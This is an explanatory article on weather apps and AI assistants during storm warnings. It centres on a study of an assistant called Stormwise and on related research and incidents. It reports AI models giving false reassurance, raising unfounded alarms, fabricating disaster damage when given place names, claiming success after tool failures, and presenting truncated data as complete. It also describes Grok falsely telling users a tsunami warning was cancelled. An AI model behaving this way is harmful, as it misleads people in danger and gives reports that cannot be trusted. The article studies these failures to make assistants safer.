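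People would learn to ignore the notices if they appeared too often. If the app normally checks every two minutes, waiting ten minutes before showing a notice would filter out most brief faults. The company should also test the notice from time to time by cutting the feed and making sure the notice appears.

These rules needn't be expensive. During a warning, a small developer without an ensemble can show the official forecast instead of its own, which deals with both the ranges and most conflicts. Companies with their own forecasts have more work, but their figures are also the ones that can contradict the warning.

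### When an app and an official warning disagree

1. **Act on the official warning.** It remains in force until it expires or the agency cancels it, whatever the app's next update shows.
2. **Read the warning itself.** Use the agency's website or a local station, and check the area, the start time and the hazard. Preparing for ice is different from preparing for snow.
3. **If the app is milder, don't cancel anything.** Its figure may be older than the warning, or may come from a single model run.
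4. **If the app is more severe, take cheap precautions now.** Charge phones, buy food and medicine, or travel earlier, then check the next official update.
5. **Don't use a third app to break the tie.** It may use the same model as the first. Look for a local forecaster who explains why the forecasts differ.
6. **If no official source is available, keep following the last warning and turn on a battery or car radio.** If water is rising or branches are coming down, move away from the danger without waiting for any forecast to confirm it.

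## AI assistants that answer questions about storms

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT combines whatever it has found into one answer, whereas a weather app shows the official warning separately from its own forecast. Someone who asks an assistant "Is it safe here tonight?" may not be able to tell whether it checked for warnings.

The leading models can already answer most questions about what people should do in a storm. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 92% on weather disasters in every version of the test in *DisastQA* (2026), which covers disaster management. But a model's training data can't include a flash flood warning that began ten minutes ago, so the model has to look up current warnings.

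### From question to answer

Stormwise, an open-source assistant that helps people prepare for severe weather, follows a typical sequence. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, by its developer, Fadurudeen (2026), reports that it converts the place into coordinates, then requests current conditions from a free weather service and active alerts from the National Weather Service. A language model uses both to fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", the steps to take and its reasoning.

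Each step can fail without producing an error message. If the software uses the coordinates of the city centre, it can miss a flood warning that covers only the user's suburb.

A general-purpose chatbot may not check for weather alerts. Live search takes time and computing power, so an automatic system decides which questions need it. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, ChatGPT answered that this had not happened. Asked the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). A question like "Can I camp by the river tonight?" doesn't even mention a news event, so a chatbot could easily treat it as a request for general advice.

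The alert feed can also be incomplete. Mike Gerber of the National Weather Service said in 2023 that the agency's feed leaves out all but a few of the alerts that other public safety agencies send through IPAWS. An assistant that reads only this feed could report a flood warning but miss a sheriff's evacuation order.

Models are bad at noticing such gaps. In an example from *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), a service returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the assistant presents them as all of the records. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models in 1,920 trials, deliberately breaking their tools in some and leaving others fault-free for comparison. The models reacted to 91.3% of explicit errors but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values, and they reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Telling them to check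 each result did not help. An empty list of alerts is an especially plausible wrong value because most places have no alerts most of the time.

A model given the right data can still ignore it or make something up. In *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), the best of 19 models used its tools without such faults 86% of the time. The answer can also depend on whether the user types or speaks. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit, 2026) tested three openly available models on the same emergency questions in text and in audio, and none answered consistently.

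### The false-reassurance study

Fadurudeen tested Stormwise in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning, and also tried a version without access to alerts. That version answered that there were no active alerts, although the weather service had issued two. Fadurudeen's study, published in November 2026, measured how often this happens.

From 19 to 23 October 2026, Fadurudeen recorded real US alerts together with the weather conditions at the time, because the weather service's feed serves mainly the alerts in force. This produced 117 cases that could be replayed later: 69 with an active alert, 32 American locations with none, and 16 places abroad that the feed doesn't cover. Five versions of the assistant, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered every case:

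| Version | Sees alerts | Instructions to the model | False reassurance | Alarm on quiet cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Stormwise's own | 0 of 66 | 0% |
| Alerts only | Yes | Neutral | 0 of 69 | 87.5% |
| Blind | No | Neutral | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% |
| Blind with disclosure | No | Neutral, plus an order to say it can't see alerts | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% |
| Plain question | No | None | 0 of 69 | Not measured |

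Three requests failed, probably because the answers exceeded a length limit, so the full version has only 66 answers. The failed requests were among the more complicated cases, and those users would have received no guidance. The plain question has a zero only because the model gave no advice in any of the 69 cases and instead asked what the user was preparing for.

In its false reassurances, the blind model described calm conditions or reported no immediate threat, but it never explicitly denied that an alert existed. It still had current weather data, which is a poor guide to some hazards. For example, a river can flood under a clear sky after heavy rain upstream.

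Surprisingly, instructing the model to state what information it lacked didn't help. It did so in 12 of 69 answers, but 31 others were falsely reassuring, compared with 26 without the instruction. The increase could easily be chance (*p* = 0.40), so the instruction probably didn't make the answers worse.

#### Why didn't disclosure help?

A similar instruction worked much better in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed six models a tool failure and counted how often the models then claimed a success they had no evidence for. The rate was 22.8% with ordinary instructions and 9.3% when the models were told to be open about failures. It fell to 0.8% when the models had to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

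Those models received an error message, while Fadurudeen's blind model simply received no alerts. Stormwise's severity scale may also matter because it has no "unknown" option, so a model that receives no alerts still has to choose a level. Nobody has tested whether adding that option would help.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the problem was concentrated in certain kinds of request. When the user demanded a definite choice, their first three models made false claims in 85% of answers under ordinary instructions. A question like "Is it safe here tonight?" comes close to demanding such a choice.

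#### Labelling the answers

Fadurudeen labelled all 342 answers to the alert cases by hand, without seeing which version had produced them. In a first yes-or-no pass over 108 answers, six of the full version's 66 (9.1%) were marked as false reassurance. Fadurudeen reread those six, decided that none denied the danger, and wrote a new scheme with seven categories. Under the new scheme, only answers that denied an alert or a hazard counted as false reassurance, and the full version's rate fell to zero.

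It is fair to be suspicious when a developer changes the scoring and the developer's own system then gets a perfect result. Fadurudeen acknowledges the risk and publishes the count for each category, so anyone can apply a stricter standard. If answers that downplayed the alert or discussed the wrong hazard also count as failures, the rates are:

- full version: 7 of 66 (11%)
- alerts only: 3 of 69 (4%)
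- blind: 52 of 69 (75%)
- blind with disclosure: 47 of 69 (68%)

The benefit of live alerts is therefore large under either definition, but the 0% depends on the narrower one.

Relying on an automatic search for reassuring phrases would have been far more misleading. The search found only four of the 57 false reassurances, and in its results the disclosure instruction appeared to cut the rate from 21.7% to 5.8%.

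#### Limits of the study

The weather service had rated only nine of the 69 alerts "severe" and none "extreme", and the largest group was coastal alerts, so the 37.7% does not estimate how often chatbots give false reassurance in hurricanes. The computer that recorded the alerts was in sleep mode for 77% of the period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for tornadoes and flash floods. The rate could be higher on the calm evening before a major storm and lower once strong winds arrive.

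The study also covers only one model and one system. Its only rater built that system and had entered it in a competition with prize money. The study didn't measure the quality of the advice. These limits are serious but unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 4–11% against 68–75%.

### Alarm on quiet days

Giving the model alerts did not stop it from reporting danger when there were none. With neutral instructions, the alerts-only version reported some level of danger in 28 of the 32 quiet cases, but 27 of those 28 ratings were only "minor". It reported "moderate" or higher danger in 3.1% of quiet cases, compared with 46.9% for both blind versions.

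Stormwise's instructions to its model include a sentence requiring it to say plainly when there are no active alerts and not to invent urgency. Fadurudeen predicted that this sentence mattered, then tested it. Adding it to the neutral instructions cut the alarm rate from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing it from Stormwise's full instructions raised the rate only from 0% to 3.1%, a single case. The sentence is clearly useful, but something else in the full instructions has much the same effect, and nobody has identified what it is.

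Even the reduced rate would be a nuisance, because most nights are quiet. In a town with alerts on 20 nights a year, an assistant with a 31.3% alarm rate would raise about 108 false alarms on the other 345 nights. Researchers disagree about how much false alarms weaken people's response to warnings, but few people would keep asking an assistant that was wrong that often.

### Test alerts taken as real

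An early version of Fadurudeen's collection had 79 alert cases, including ten tsunami warnings that were all tests. Fadurudeen noticed this only because one of the model's answers identified the alert as a test. Stormwise does not filter out such messages, so it could tell a user to prepare for a tsunami when the alert is only a test.

Software can easily separate actual alerts from tests and exercises, because every alert in the Common Alerting Protocol has a status field. Google's *AlertStatus* lists the values as Actual, Exercise, System, Test and Draft, and Google publishes only alerts marked "Actual". An assistant's software should apply the same filter before passing alerts to the model.

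### Inventing disaster damage

After a storm, responders may ask a model whether a satellite image shows damaged buildings, and they are likely to say where it was taken. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (November 2026), Chen, Dai and colleagues tested how naming the place affects the answer. They showed 27 models images from before and after 43 disasters, and changed only a sentence naming the place.

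Without a place name, the models reported damage in 7.4% of images in which every building was intact. Naming the place, without mentioning any disaster, raised this to 12.6%, and adding the disaster's date raised it to 21.6%. When shown a plain grey image, the models reported damage 9.2% of the time if they had the place and date, compared with 0.8% if they didn't.

The models also found slightly more of the real damage when given the place name, 72.7% instead of 68.5%, but this doesn't make up for the extra errors. If 50 of 1,000 neighbourhoods are damaged, a model without the name correctly reports damage in about 34 of them and wrongly reports it in 70 others. With the name, it correctly reports 36 and wrongly reports 120, so the share of its damage reports that are correct falls from about a third to less than a quarter.

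But when the researchers labelled the same images with the name of a place without a famous disaster, the models found only 54.5% of the real damage. In a simulated choice between a damaged site and an intact one, the models sent the only rescue team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster-linked name and the damaged site didn't. The usual safeguards either made models miss more real damage or left more cases unanswered.

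These experiments used images, so they don't show whether a chatbot exaggerates the current risk in a city known for a past hurricane. Developers could easily test that by giving the chatbot the same forecast with different city names. For damage assessment, a sensible precaution is to ask the model about the image before giving it the location, and to have a person check any report that changes once the model has the location.

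### Errors by public chatbots

In the clearest storm example from 2025–2026, a county emergency manager published an incorrect graphic made by a chatbot. It showed a "sting jet", a narrow stream of violent wind, threatening the Alabama coast when Hurricane Isaias struck in October 2026. Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who heard about the graphic from a meteorologist, said the manager had wanted people to focus on the local risk (Bittle, 2026, *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*). The chatbot produced the dramatic picture he asked for, and his position probably made it more believable.

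In the best-documented case of false reassurance, on 29 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrote that officials had cancelled Hawaii's tsunami warning at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe". The warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Users complained of similar mistakes in Google's AI search summaries. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) also describes the Grok error, along with AI-made videos of giant waves that drew millions of views.

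These cases can't show how common such errors are. Grok's replies are public, while most people's conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders are much more likely to notice Grok's errors. Chatbots can also be very accurate about current events. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, asked six of them 150 questions a day about that day's BBC news for two weeks in February 2026, and the best three got about 94–96% right. Their accuracy fell sharply when the question contained a small mistake. People in a storm make such mistakes too, for example by asking whether the roads are clear "now that the warning is over" when the warning is still in effect.

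### What a safe assistant needs

No forecaster can approve each answer before the user reads it, so most of the safeguards have to be in the software. The software should fetch live alerts for every question about safety in a particular place, instead of relying on the model to trigger the search. It also needs a source for evacuation orders and should filter out test, cancelled and expired alerts.

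AccuWeather (2026) launched an app within ChatGPT that provides forecasts and government advisories. Users have to connect it themselves, and many will not think to do so until a storm is close.

The official instruction should reach the user word for word. Stormwise gives its model only the headline details of each alert, without the weather service's advice on what to do. According to NOAA, alert messages for the most dangerous hazards also contain the text of the phone alert. The software can show this text above the model's answer or read it aloud first, and the model can then explain it or answer questions about it.

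If the warning feed is missing, the assistant should not reassure users. The software should insert a fixed sentence such as "I can't check official warnings right now, so I can't tell you whether it's safe", and direct the user to a local station or weather radio. The model can still give general advice, such as never driving through floodwater. Some users will find this annoying on a quiet night, but without the feed the assistant can't distinguish a quiet night from a dangerous one.

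A user may still be in danger when a working feed shows no warnings. On the evening before the Texas flood of July 2025, an assistant in Kerr County would have found a flood watch but no flash flood warning. It could have said accurately that there were no warnings, but telling the user they were fine would have been terrible advice. A good answer would have mentioned the watch, said when the feed was checked, and reminded the user to keep phone alerts on overnight.

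As with weather models, developers need to test these assistants on both dangerous and quiet days. The dangerous cases should include hurricanes and tornadoes, which Fadurudeen's collection lacks. The tests should also include a disconnected feed, test alerts, questions with false premises, and the same questions asked aloud. As with airlines' ash forecasts, showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent cases without a failure. Fadurudeen had 59 independent events. People other than the developers should label the answers, using definitions fixed in advance. Labelling takes time, but running the model is cheap. All 819 requests in Fadurudeen's study cost about $7 in total.
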